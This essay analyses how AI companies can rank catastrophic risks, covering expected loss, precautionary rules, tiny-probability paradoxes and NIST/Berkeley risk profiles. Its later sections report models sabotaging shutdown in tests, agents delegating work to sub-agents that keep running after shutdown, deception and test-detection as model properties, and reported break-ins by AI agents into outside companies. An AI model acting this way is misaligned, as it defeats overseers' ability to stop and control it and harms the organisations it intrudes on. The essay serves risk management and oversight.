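Probably the best argument for the product is that it treats the people at risk equally. R5 has a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing 50,000 people each year, which gives it the same expected deaths as a hazard that kills exactly 25 people every year. If each hazard is equally likely to kill anyone in a country of 50 million, each person's chance of dying from it is 1 in 2 million a year, so nobody has a selfish reason to care which the company fixes first. If the company always chose to prevent steady deaths first,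 it would sometimes save 20 lives a year when it could have saved an average of 25.

Expected losses can also be added together, even when the risks are related. If the company splits R5 into ten equally likely routes, each has an expected loss of $25 million and the total is still $250 million. The company can always recover the total by adding the parts, which it can't do with matrix scores.

Some objections to expected loss are about how the loss was estimated, not about using expected loss to rank risks. Fifty thousand deaths in one month might overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths, so they could be worse than the same number spread over decades. In that case, the company should enter a larger loss for R5. If it also gave R5 a bonus for being catastrophic, it would count the same harm twice.

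A weaker argument for ranking by expected loss is that losses average out in the long run. This is true of frequent losses such as customer refunds, but no single year would have R5's average of 25 deaths, because in each year either nobody dies or about 50,000 people do. And if a disaster destroys the society that suffers it, there are no later years over which to average the loss.

### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

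Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, helped develop an argument for being more careful with irreversible decisions. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a government can either preserve or turn into farmland. If the government preserves the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but clearing it now removes that choice. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting brings new information.

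Publishing an AI model's weights is similar, since the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose the invented company can publish now or sell access through its own service for a year while it runs a laboratory trial. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would eventually do $1 billion of harm. The total benefit to everyone is $100 million a year if the company publishes and $40 million a year if it sells access. For simplicity, private access does no harm and the trial always correctly shows whether the model is dangerous.

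| Decision | Expected net benefit over two years |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 million |
| Keep private for both years | 40 + 40 = $80 million |
| Keep private for a year, then publish only if safe | 40 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = $134 million |

A company that compared only the first two rows would publish. Waiting is better than either, and the quasi-option value is $34 million, the difference between waiting and the best immediate commitment. The company should pay at most that much for the trial.

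The result depends heavily on what share of dangerous models the trial detects. If it missed half of them, waiting would be worth only $87 million and the company should publish now. Waiting breaks even if the trial detects about 64% of them. A trial as small as Hong and colleagues', which had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, might not be worth waiting for.

Every figure in this example is an expected value, so the company can account for option value by including waiting among its options and still use expected loss. The OECD likewise warns against treating quasi-option value as an extra component of a forest's value. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries.

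Option value does not always favor delay. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two irreversible losses, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that happens during a delay can no longer be prevented. An AI company has the same problem when it puts off repairing a weak safeguard until it has better evidence. Option value supports delaying a release that can't be undone, but it gives little reason to delay an inexpensive protection.

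The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or large an irreversible harm is should "purchase an 'option'" that lets them prevent it later. An option has a price, so the principle doesn't justify unlimited caution.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

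The register gives R5 a single loss of $500 billion, but some attacks would be worse. How much this matters depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. The table starts from R5's 0.0005 and shows the expected loss per year from attacks of each size, under different assumptions about how much rarer an attack ten times as large would be:

| Loss | 20 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
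|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| $5 trillion | $125 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| $50 trillion | $62.5 million | $250 million | $1 billion |
| $500 trillion | $31.25 million | $250 million | $2 billion |
| Total if continued forever | $500 million | No limit | No limit |

In the last column, the largest and least likely attacks account for most of the expected loss. The world's wealth is finite, so dollar losses can't grow forever, but the expected loss still depends on the largest loss the company counts.

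Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found a deeper version of the problem, which he called the dismal theorem. He assumed that people value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poorer. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, the amount that people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is:

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

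Here β discounts the future and η measures risk aversion. As C approaches zero, C^(−η) grows without limit, even though nobody can lose more than they have.

Suppose consumption growth follows a normal distribution whose spread people have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for their uncertainty about the spread, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a "fat" tail. Extreme outcomes are still rare, but their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as losses grow. The expected value of that extra unit is therefore infinite.

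Weitzman kept the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to λ, the value people place on avoiding the end of civilization. With η at 2, a λ of 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1%. By his theorem, E[M] goes to infinity as λ does, for any fixed amount of data and prior knowledge.

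The theorem requires some risk aversion however poor people become, a spread that they learn about only from finite data, and no prior knowledge that limits the total damage. Prior beliefs must also give enough probability to a very large spread. If λ is fixed and the data keep accumulating, E[M] instead approaches its true, finite value. So the theorem does not prove that any actual risk deserves infinite spending. Weitzman argues that, in practice, limiting the damage removes the infinity, but the answer can then depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

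This probably applies better to the most severe AI risks, such as permanent loss of control over AI, than to the infrastructure attack (R4) or billing errors, because the most severe risks have few relevant observations and no obvious ceiling on the damage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity in a model of AI and economic growth. In the model, a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if AI would bring fast growth and the planner discounts the future only slightly.

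A company can test whether the problem affects its own decisions by entering several loss levels instead of one, raising the ceiling, and seeing what changes. In the invented register, R5 is already first, so a higher ceiling can't move it up but could greatly change how much prevention is worth.

### When nobody can assign a probability

Expected loss requires a probability, and for a truly new danger there may be no sound way to choose one. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

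One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first you receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second.

The example works because it meets conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcome of the other option unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. In the example, caution means giving up an extra $50, which is easy to do. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases could mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition about gains often fails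 for AI.

Economists have objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases without them. He accepts the objection where the probability is known to lie in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. R5 is close to such a case because the company's experts agreed on a range of low probabilities, so the company knows enough about R5 not to need maximin.

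The company can use break-even analysis instead. The experts' range put R5's expected loss between $5 million and $2.5 billion a year. Wherever the true figure lies in that range, a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying at $3 million a year but not at $3 billion. The company needs to know more about the probability only if the safeguard's annual price falls within the range.

Sunstein's own position is more moderate than maximin. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as well as for pandemics, if the danger is truly catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His earlier Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, is based on the difference between known and unknown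 probabilities and on people's failure to appreciate the *expected value* of truly catastrophic losses. The second of these is a reason to use expected loss properly.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies another of his formulations, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the danger. That seems right, but "regulation" covers anything from a reporting rule to a ban, and the principle alone doesn't determine which measures are worth their cost.

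### Precaution has costs and risks too

A company could try to avoid calculating expected loss by forbidding anything that might cause a catastrophe. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strongest form of such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, blocking every question about viruses would reduce R5 but might also slow work on a vaccine.

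Worst-case rules also ignore useful knowledge about likelihood. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein imagines a society facing many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and an equal number of serious hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. If it followed maximin, it would address the catastrophic hazards first and might run out of money before it reached a serious harm that was almost certain to happen.

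Maximin also works poorly for a risk register because one can imagine almost any entry leading to mass death. A leak of personal data could expose a diplomat to blackmail, and the blackmail could start a war. If the company ranked entries by their worst conceivable outcome, most would tie for first place. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic prevents this, but it reintroduces a judgment about likelihood.

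### Pascal's mugging

The opposite worry is that expected loss gives tiny probabilities too much influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A few symbols can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. If a claim loses credibility only in proportion to the length of its description, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

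In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal larger and larger rewards for his wallet, until Pascal's commitment to maximizing expected utility requires him to hand it over.

The register is open to the same trick. Someone could submit a risk with an annual probability of one in a quadrillion and a loss of $10^24, on the grounds that it would destroy all future civilization. Its expected loss would be $1 billion a year, four times that of R5. The company would have no evidence for either number, and someone else could always submit a larger loss.

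This is hard to fix without creating another problem. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, people should give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, they may pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

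The conflict shows up in a chain of choices that begins with saving 1,000 lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. If each step multiplies the benefit enormously and cuts the chance by 1% of its current value, then after 2,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), has to prefer that gamble to the certain 1,000 lives, which is reckless. The alternatives are to refuse some step, which is timid, or to accept every step and deny that "better than" is transitive.

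A non-transitive theory is useless for a register, because it could rank the first risk above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. So the company has to choose between recklessness and timidity, at least for extreme cases. One timid option, for instance, is to cap the loss it enters for any one risk and treat all losses above the cap as equal. This puts a top category back on the impact scale, though the company could set the cap far above $10 million.

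### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

Many people would disregard the one-in-a-quadrillion entry. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines a *de minimis* risk as one so small that people may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. A company could set a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and delete every risk below it.

R5, at 1 in 2,000, would be above this cutoff. But if the company listed its ten routes separately, each would have a probability of 1 in 20,000 and all ten would be excluded. Shortening the period has a similar effect, because R5's probability is only about 1.4 in a million per day. The danger to the public would be the same in each case. Splitting a risk can therefore remove it altogether under a cutoff, whereas expected loss would only be spread over several entries.

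The US National Academies raise the same problem for drinking water. Knowing that no single chemical carries a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year would hardly reassure anyone if the water contained hundreds of such chemicals. Five hundred of them, each just under that limit, would together carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) concludes that a theory of how people should decide should not include a probability cutoff below which risks are ignored. It argues that a cutoff either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, even someone's certain death, or is impossible to use for people with limited time and information. Suppose someone is certain to die in one of a million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in a million, so a cutoff above that level, applied to each way separately, would exclude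 them all even though the death is certain. Applying the cutoff to the total probability of death would avoid this, but someone would first have to find all the ways and add up their probabilities.

Terje Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* With such a threshold, a company might, for example, ignore a small probability only when it has strong evidence that the probability is small. This would prevent it from deleting R5 because of a guess, but it would not prevent splitting, since every chemical in the water could have a small and well-studied risk. Smith instead adds a concept of risk to decision theory that does not rely on probability.

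Cutoffs can also rule out sensible precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining it for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he considers it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

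A company needs a way to avoid studying every scenario that anyone can invent. It could derive a probability cutoff from the register. The smallest expected loss there is $190,000 a year, so a risk with a loss of $500 billion would rank below all five entries if its annual probability were under about 1 in 2.6 million. Skipping such a risk saves time without changing the top of the list. The company should first add up the probabilities of all the routes to the same harm, and it should lower the cutoff if the possible loss is larger. Because this cutoff still relies on expected loss, it doesn't protect against someone who submits an absurdly large loss.

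### How low is "low probability"?

These puzzles involve probabilities such as one in a quadrillion, and published estimates for AI are far higher. In a 2023 survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gave AI-caused extinction only a 0.38% chance by the end of the century. Even this lower estimate, if spread equally over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 50 billion times the probability in the mugger's entry.

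These estimates may all be far too high, and none is a measured frequency. But anyone who rejects them has to argue about the evidence. Mentioning Pascal's mugging isn't enough, because few people would ignore a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of their own death if they could remove it cheaply.

The comparison is less one-sided for a single decision, because the relevant probability is then the *change* that the decision makes. A safeguard that removes a tenth of R5 lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 20,000 a year, which is still an ordinary safety problem. A small company that spends a day discussing extinction might change the probability of extinction by one in a trillion or not at all, and its estimate of the benefit would be almost entirely made up. Expected loss is much less useful in that case, whatever the total risk.

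### What each rule would do to the register

For the five invented risks, the rules mostly agree on the order:

| Rule | Order | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | R5, R4, R2, R3, R1 | Pay up to $250 million a year to eliminate R5 |
| Expected loss with option value | Same | Also delay irreversible releases when a good enough trial is available |
| Expected loss with a heavy tail | Same | Test how the value of preventing R5 changes with the assumed ceiling |
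| Ranking by worst listed loss | Same | Prevent R5 first, whatever that costs |
| Cutoff at 1 in 1,000 a year | R4, R2, R3, R1 | Ignore R5 |

The rankings under the different rules would differ much more if R5's probability were 1 in 10 million a year. Its expected loss would then be $50,000, below that of the wrong customer advice, so it would rank last by expected loss. It would still rank first by worst loss, and most probability cutoffs would exclude it. The company would then have to decide which rule to follow. At 1 in 2,000, it can put R5 first without making that choice, as long as it doesn't adopt a cutoff high enough to exclude it.

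## Profiles of the NIST framework that single out catastrophic risks

A company can first decide whether the danger of the biological attack (R5) is acceptable and then rank only the remaining risks, instead of ranking the attack against wrong customer advice. NIST's framework allows this but doesn't explain how to do it. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have tried to provide instructions, first in guidance addressed to NIST and then in two profiles. They use "catastrophic" to mean severe harm to society as a whole, although their impact scale doesn't specify a number of deaths for the term.

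### Adding society to an old impact scale

While drafting the framework, NIST said it was open to covering catastrophic risks but needed practical guidance, not high-level principles. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write this guidance and drafted it themselves in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They last revised it in February 2023, a month after version 1.0 of the framework came out, so that companies could use the two together.

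Their impact scale copies the five levels of SP 800-30 almost word for word. The main change is at the "high" level, where they add factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

- failures that hit several high-stakes areas together, such as critical infrastructure and essential services
- other effects that build up or spread through society, such as one bias affecting a large share of the population
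- many possible high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, as with a general-purpose model or a system that can improve its own algorithms
- large harms from badly specified goals, such as a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term aim

The first factor matters because many products can run on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI tool that fails on 1 day in 100. If the tools fail independently, about one hospital has a failure on an average day, and there is practically no chance of 50 failures on the same day. If all the tools run on one model and fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but on 1 day in 100 all the hospitals lose the tool at once and can't send patients to each other. A company that adds up the expected losses hospital by hospital would miss this difference, so it has to enter the joint failure as a separate risk with a larger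 loss.

Misuse is easy to leave out of a risk register written from a product plan, because the plan lists only intended uses, which don't include an attack on infrastructure (R4) or R5. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask companies to search for misuse at every major stage of development, for example with red teams, who try to attack or abuse the system. For each case, the company should consider whether someone could attack the AI system or use it to attack somebody else.

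The second factor also covers events that are improbable in any one year but fairly likely over a longer period. This restores a little of the attention to aggregate risk that NIST dropped after its 2021 concept paper, though without a method for adding the risks up.

Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to concentrate on the most likely scenarios or ignore those whose probability or magnitude they can't measure yet, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. This guidance is firmer than NIST's Measure 3.2 and keeps R5 in the register, but it doesn't specify how the company should rate that risk.

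The added factors work better for identifying dangerous systems than for ranking risks. Every general-purpose model has many possible misuses, and the invented company sells only general-purpose models. If its raters applied that factor to the model instead of to each event, even wrong customer advice would be rated as high impact. Barrett and colleagues suggest a better use for the factors, as screening questions to identify the systems most in need of a thorough assessment.

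A higher impact rating also does little to raise R5's priority, because the Berkeley scale does not change NIST's table for combining likelihood and impact ratings.

### The general-purpose profile, step by step

In the same guidance, the researchers urged NIST to write a profile for general-purpose models. They then wrote one themselves and published the first version in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is version 1.1, dated January 2025. It is mainly for developers of the largest models, including those who publish their weights and those who use their models only internally.

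The profile follows the framework's numbered outcomes and marks some of them as high priority, meaning the minimum that its users should do. Five of the outcomes determine what happens to a catastrophic risk:

| Outcome | What the developer should do | High priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Yes |
| Map 5.1 | Find out whether the model could have catastrophic impacts | Yes |
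| Measure 3.2 | Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | Yes |
| Manage 1.1 | Check all of this before deciding whether to proceed | Yes |
| Manage 1.2 | Rank risks by impact and likelihood | No |

Under Map 5.1, the researchers ask developers to consider the size of an impact and "not just" its likelihood, particularly if the harm would be irreversible and catastrophic. They expand the 2022 list of factors to include damage to democratic processes, direct physical harm (for instance, through robots) and labor market disruption. They also add properties of the model itself, such as an ability to manipulate or deceive people, and situational awareness, which includes detecting whether it is being tested.

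They expect the impact to be greater when more of these factors are present, and say that a later version may include a scoring system. Simply counting the factors would be a poor way to score impact, because R5 needs only the misuse factor, while an annoying but fairly harmless chatbot might have three.

A more useful suggestion is that, after the rating, developers consider estimating the harm in deaths or in quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life weighted by health. Barrett and colleagues point out that these estimates can show which scenarios would be orders of magnitude worse than others. For the invented company, they would distinguish a scenario that kills 50,000 people from one that kills a single person.

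Under Measure 3.2, developers should track risks that have no good metric, for example in a risk register, even if they can only describe them in words. One such risk is that training appears to have aligned a model but has failed in a way that current techniques for examining its internals can't reveal. The profile also repeats a suggestion from NIST's Playbook to document the "rate of occurrence" of risks that are difficult to measure. This is hard to do when the rate is unknown, and a developer can probably do no better than a range, such as the one the invented company's experts gave for R5.

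The researchers also recommend, under Measure 3.1, deciding in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as a near miss, a safeguard that doesn't work as expected, or AI capabilities that arrive earlier than planned. This takes little effort and is especially useful for rare catastrophes, since one incident can multiply the estimated probability several times.

Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1 then remove the worst risks from the ordinary ranking. Under Map 1.5, the developer sets policies on how much risk is unacceptable, using numbers, descriptions or both. It should base them on its own risk tolerance and on widely shared views of what is unacceptable for users, communities and society. This partly answers the objection that NIST lets a company decide how much risk other people should bear, although the company still decides which views are widely shared.

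Under Manage 1.1, the developer checks these thresholds whenever it decides on a major stage or investment. The researchers read NIST's sentence about stopping when "catastrophic risks are present" as a strong suggestion to treat such risks as unacceptable. They therefore apply it to the decision on whether to proceed, and leave the ranking of treatments to Manage 1.2. The profile usefully states this division, which NIST never spelled out.

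### After the risk passes the threshold

Under the profile's brief instructions for ranking risks, developers should use both impact and likelihood "as appropriate" and should not ignore risks that are hard to assess. Since Manage 1.2 isn't a high-priority step, a developer can meet the profile's minimum expectations without following these instructions.

This leaves a sharp drop in priority at the threshold. Suppose the invented company decides that a mass-casualty attack is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year. R5, at 1 in 2,000, is acceptable, so the company proceeds and ranks it with its other risks. If it uses its original matrix, R5 scores 5 and ties for last. The same risk would have stopped the project if its probability had been slightly more than twice as high.

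The advice to consider the size of the impact doesn't prevent this, because a company that multiplies an impact rating of 5 by a likelihood rating of 1 has considered both. The suggestion to estimate harm in deaths would prevent it, because R5's average of 25 deaths a year would be hard to overlook, but developers need only "consider" doing so. A company that adopts the thresholds but keeps a bad matrix has therefore solved only part of the problem.

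### How probable is "substantial"?

Under Map 1.5, developers should prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of inadequately mitigated severe or catastrophic outcomes. The phrase comes from the 2022 guidance, and neither document gives a number for it. Whether a catastrophic risk gets separate treatment therefore depends on its likelihood, which is awkward because nobody can measure it.

Other sources give an idea of how far apart reasonable readings could be. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, report that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, calls a failure "frequent" if its chance is above 1 in 1,000 a year. As an illustration, they suggest an acceptable limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, without specifying a period. The table treats every figure as yearly, and its last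 column uses the top of the range that the invented company's experts gave for R5:

| Where "substantial" begins | R5 at 1 in 2,000 | R5 at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1%, where the lowest category in Gipiškis and colleagues' matrix ends | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000, where the IEC's "frequent" begins | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 100,000, from Wasil and colleagues | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

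Hardly anyone would call 1 in 2,000 substantial in everyday English, but an engineer used to the IEC's scale might, because it is half the rate of a "frequent" failure. Evan Murphy co-wrote both the profile, which uses the word "substantial", and "Affirmative safety", which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000.

There are good reasons not to set a number in a voluntary profile meant for every large developer. Any figure would have been easy to dispute in 2025, and developers could have used the dispute as an excuse to reject the rest of the profile. But if each developer sets its own number, the one with the most to gain from proceeding will probably set the highest. The Berkeley group has since proposed numbers.

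The researchers offer a partial safeguard. For models that might have unknown abilities, they suggest leaving a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failures and the threshold, as other engineers do. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000 and requires the top of its experts' range to be below that. R5 then fails, because the top of the range, 1 in 200, is five times the threshold. The margin is valuable because it makes uncertainty count against the project. Without it, a developer could pass by picking a number from the lower half of the range.

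"Inadequately mitigated" is also open to interpretation. Under this wording, a company that considers its filters adequate has no unacceptable risk, however likely an attack would be without them.

The researchers' own example avoids some of these difficulties. A developer could decide not to build or deploy agents that can cause physical or psychological harm and have a "substantial chance" of not following human intentions, if it can't adequately prevent or detect this. Studying whether an agent follows instructions is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The 2022 version's example of a dangerous capability was controlling a robot, which version 1.1 replaced with manipulation and deception. A strict reader might apply the rule to agents that companies already run, citing the break-ins by Claude models in 2026.

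### One death and a million

A problem with the impact scale is that a single fatal accident and a failure of the national power grid can both be rated "high". This happens because Barrett and colleagues keep SP 800-30's definition of a severe or catastrophic effect, which includes harm to individuals "involving loss of life", and list their factors for society under the same level.

The "very high" level doesn't separate them reliably. It covers events with *multiple* severe or catastrophic effects, but the scale doesn't specify whether an attack that kills 50,000 people has one effect or 50,000. If each death counts as an effect, an accident that kills two people is also "very high". The IEC's categories are clearer, with one death rated "critical" and several "catastrophic", according to Wasil and colleagues. However, the top category still includes both an accident that kills two people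 and one that kills a million.

Barrett and colleagues noticed uneven spacing elsewhere on the scale. They recommend that NIST change the words "serious" and "significant" in its description of a moderate impact, so that the level sits more evenly between low and high. They don't propose a similar correction at the top, where the gap between neighboring cases is far larger. One likely reason is that a sixth or seventh level would have made their guidance less compatible with standards that companies already use.

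To decide whether to proceed, the company only has to know that the outcome is catastrophic. But a shared category can give strange results when combined with "substantial probability". Barrett and colleagues mention a suicide in which a chatbot reportedly played a part. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has a much higher than 1-in-2,000 chance of contributing to at least one death in a year. If one death is a severe outcome, someone applying these terms literally would stop the chatbot and let R5 pass.

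Map 1.5 is even broader, because it covers "significant" outcomes as well as severe and catastrophic ones. Under NIST's definitions, a significant financial loss is only a moderate impact, so the invented company's data leak (R2), which has a 20% chance of costing $5 million, arguably qualifies. Manage 1.1 applies the threshold to catastrophic outcomes alone, which is closer to what the authors seem to want. A company that adopts the profile should use this narrower wording when deciding whether to proceed, and should specify how many deaths it counts as catastrophic.

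### NIST's own profile for generative AI

NIST published its own Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and it sorts risks partly by the evidence for them. NIST writes that some risks are "likely to materialize in a given context", particularly if experience in similar contexts has demonstrated them, while others may be unlikely "or may be more speculative" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*).

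NIST is right to distinguish unlikely risks from speculative ones. A healthy 30-year-old is unlikely to die this year, and insurers know that probability well. The chance that someone uses a particular model in a biological attack is speculative, so it may or may not be low. It would be a mistake for a company to treat speculative risks as unlikely and move them all to the bottom of its list. NIST doesn't tell companies to do this, and warns against it in its original framework, but a busy reader could easily take the passage that way.

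Events can also suddenly move a risk from the speculative group to the demonstrated one. In July 2024, a model breaking into outside companies during a test would have looked speculative, but two years later it had happened and there was an investigation report on it.

NIST also changed its sentence on when to stop development. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the generative AI profile replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is broader, since a large-scale risk needn't be catastrophic and many things could occur. Taken literally, it would stop development because of a speculative risk that the same profile treats as less certain. The Berkeley wording at least requires a substantial probability, though that term is vague. Still, the change shows that NIST, a year and a half after version 1.0, wanted some risks to halt a project and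 not merely rank high on a list.

### Irreversible actions by AI agents

In February 2026, the Berkeley center published a separate profile for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls everything, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra measures such as emergency shutdown and full activity logs.

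A company should use the autonomy levels to decide how closely to supervise an agent, and estimate the possible harm separately, because autonomy is distinct from both likelihood and impact. Autonomy can raise the likelihood of harm, since nobody may be watching when an agent makes a mistake, but an L5 agent that sorts holiday photos is less dangerous than an L2 agent in a virology laboratory.

The profile also recommends that developers detect failures in real time, particularly where agents have wide powers and take "high-stakes, non-reversible actions". It divides oversight into three tiers: automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical issues.

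This is another form of separate treatment, and it is practical because the company can send an irreversible action to a human reviewer without first estimating how likely it is to go wrong. For example, deleting the only copy of a database would need review, but drafting an email wouldn't. The precaution also causes fairly little disruption, because it delays one action rather than the whole product.

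It works less well when the harm comes from many steps that each look routine. An agent might search the literature, compare suppliers and place several small orders without any single step reaching the second tier. PPC Land reports that the authors recognize this problem in risk assessment, warning that an agent's risks are more than the sum of the risks of its functions, and that agents that are safe alone may do harm together. A risk register that lists each function separately would therefore miss the risks that come from combining them.

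### Do the safeguards work on agents?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but criticizes its assumptions, mainly because the recommended controls suit a system that acts, pauses and waits for approval. An agent may carry out a long plan before any checkpoint stops it. It may also hand parts of the work to other agents, which keep running after someone shuts the first one down. Its tasks may grow beyond the permissions the company set at the start.

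The criticism of shutdown is the most convincing. The criticism of checkpoints goes too far, at least if PPC Land's account is accurate, because the profile also recommends checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and requiring human approval before it communicates externally. The critic is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, some of which, such as approval before sensitive actions, are close to what the profile already contains. Adding more approvals would also have limits because, as the profile acknowledges, agents can act faster than people can review.

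The dispute matters for prioritization because a company usually rates a risk after allowing for its safeguards. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per year of starting a serious attack, and the company assumes its shutdown mechanism works 99% of the time. The remaining risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, which may well be below the company's threshold. Stanford Law School notes that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown in 79 out of 100 cases. If shutdown failed that often in an emergency, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 127, or 79 times higher.

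Those tests don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, so the company shouldn't simply enter 79%, or enter 1% without evidence. Before the company uses a safeguard to justify calling a catastrophic risk acceptable, it should test the safeguard against an agent that is trying to get around it, with other agents already running.

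## Setting a severity threshold for separate treatment

The Berkeley profile separates a catastrophic risk from the others only if it has a "substantial probability", so a company still has to judge its likelihood first. A severity threshold avoids this by taking every risk above a set level of harm out of the common ranking, however unlikely the company thinks it is.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

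Suppose the invented company treats a risk separately if one incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A catastrophe here means a harm above that threshold, except where a source uses a different one. The attack on infrastructure (R4), with a loss of $2 billion, and the biological attack (R5), with 50,000 deaths, would both leave the ranking, even if the company thought their probabilities were 1 in 10 million. The wrong customer advice (R1), the data leak (R2) and the discriminatory hiring output (R3) would stay, because none of them would cost more than $5 million.

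The threshold doesn't fix the company's matrix, which still ranks the wrong advice above the data leak although the leak's expected loss is five times larger. But misranking these three risks would do much less harm than ranking R5 last. The threshold also requires only a rough estimate of the harm. The company's experts give probabilities for R5 that differ by a factor of 500, but they can probably agree that a successful attack would kill more than 50 people.

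The figures come from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law for developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The cutoff of 50 has no natural basis, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly.

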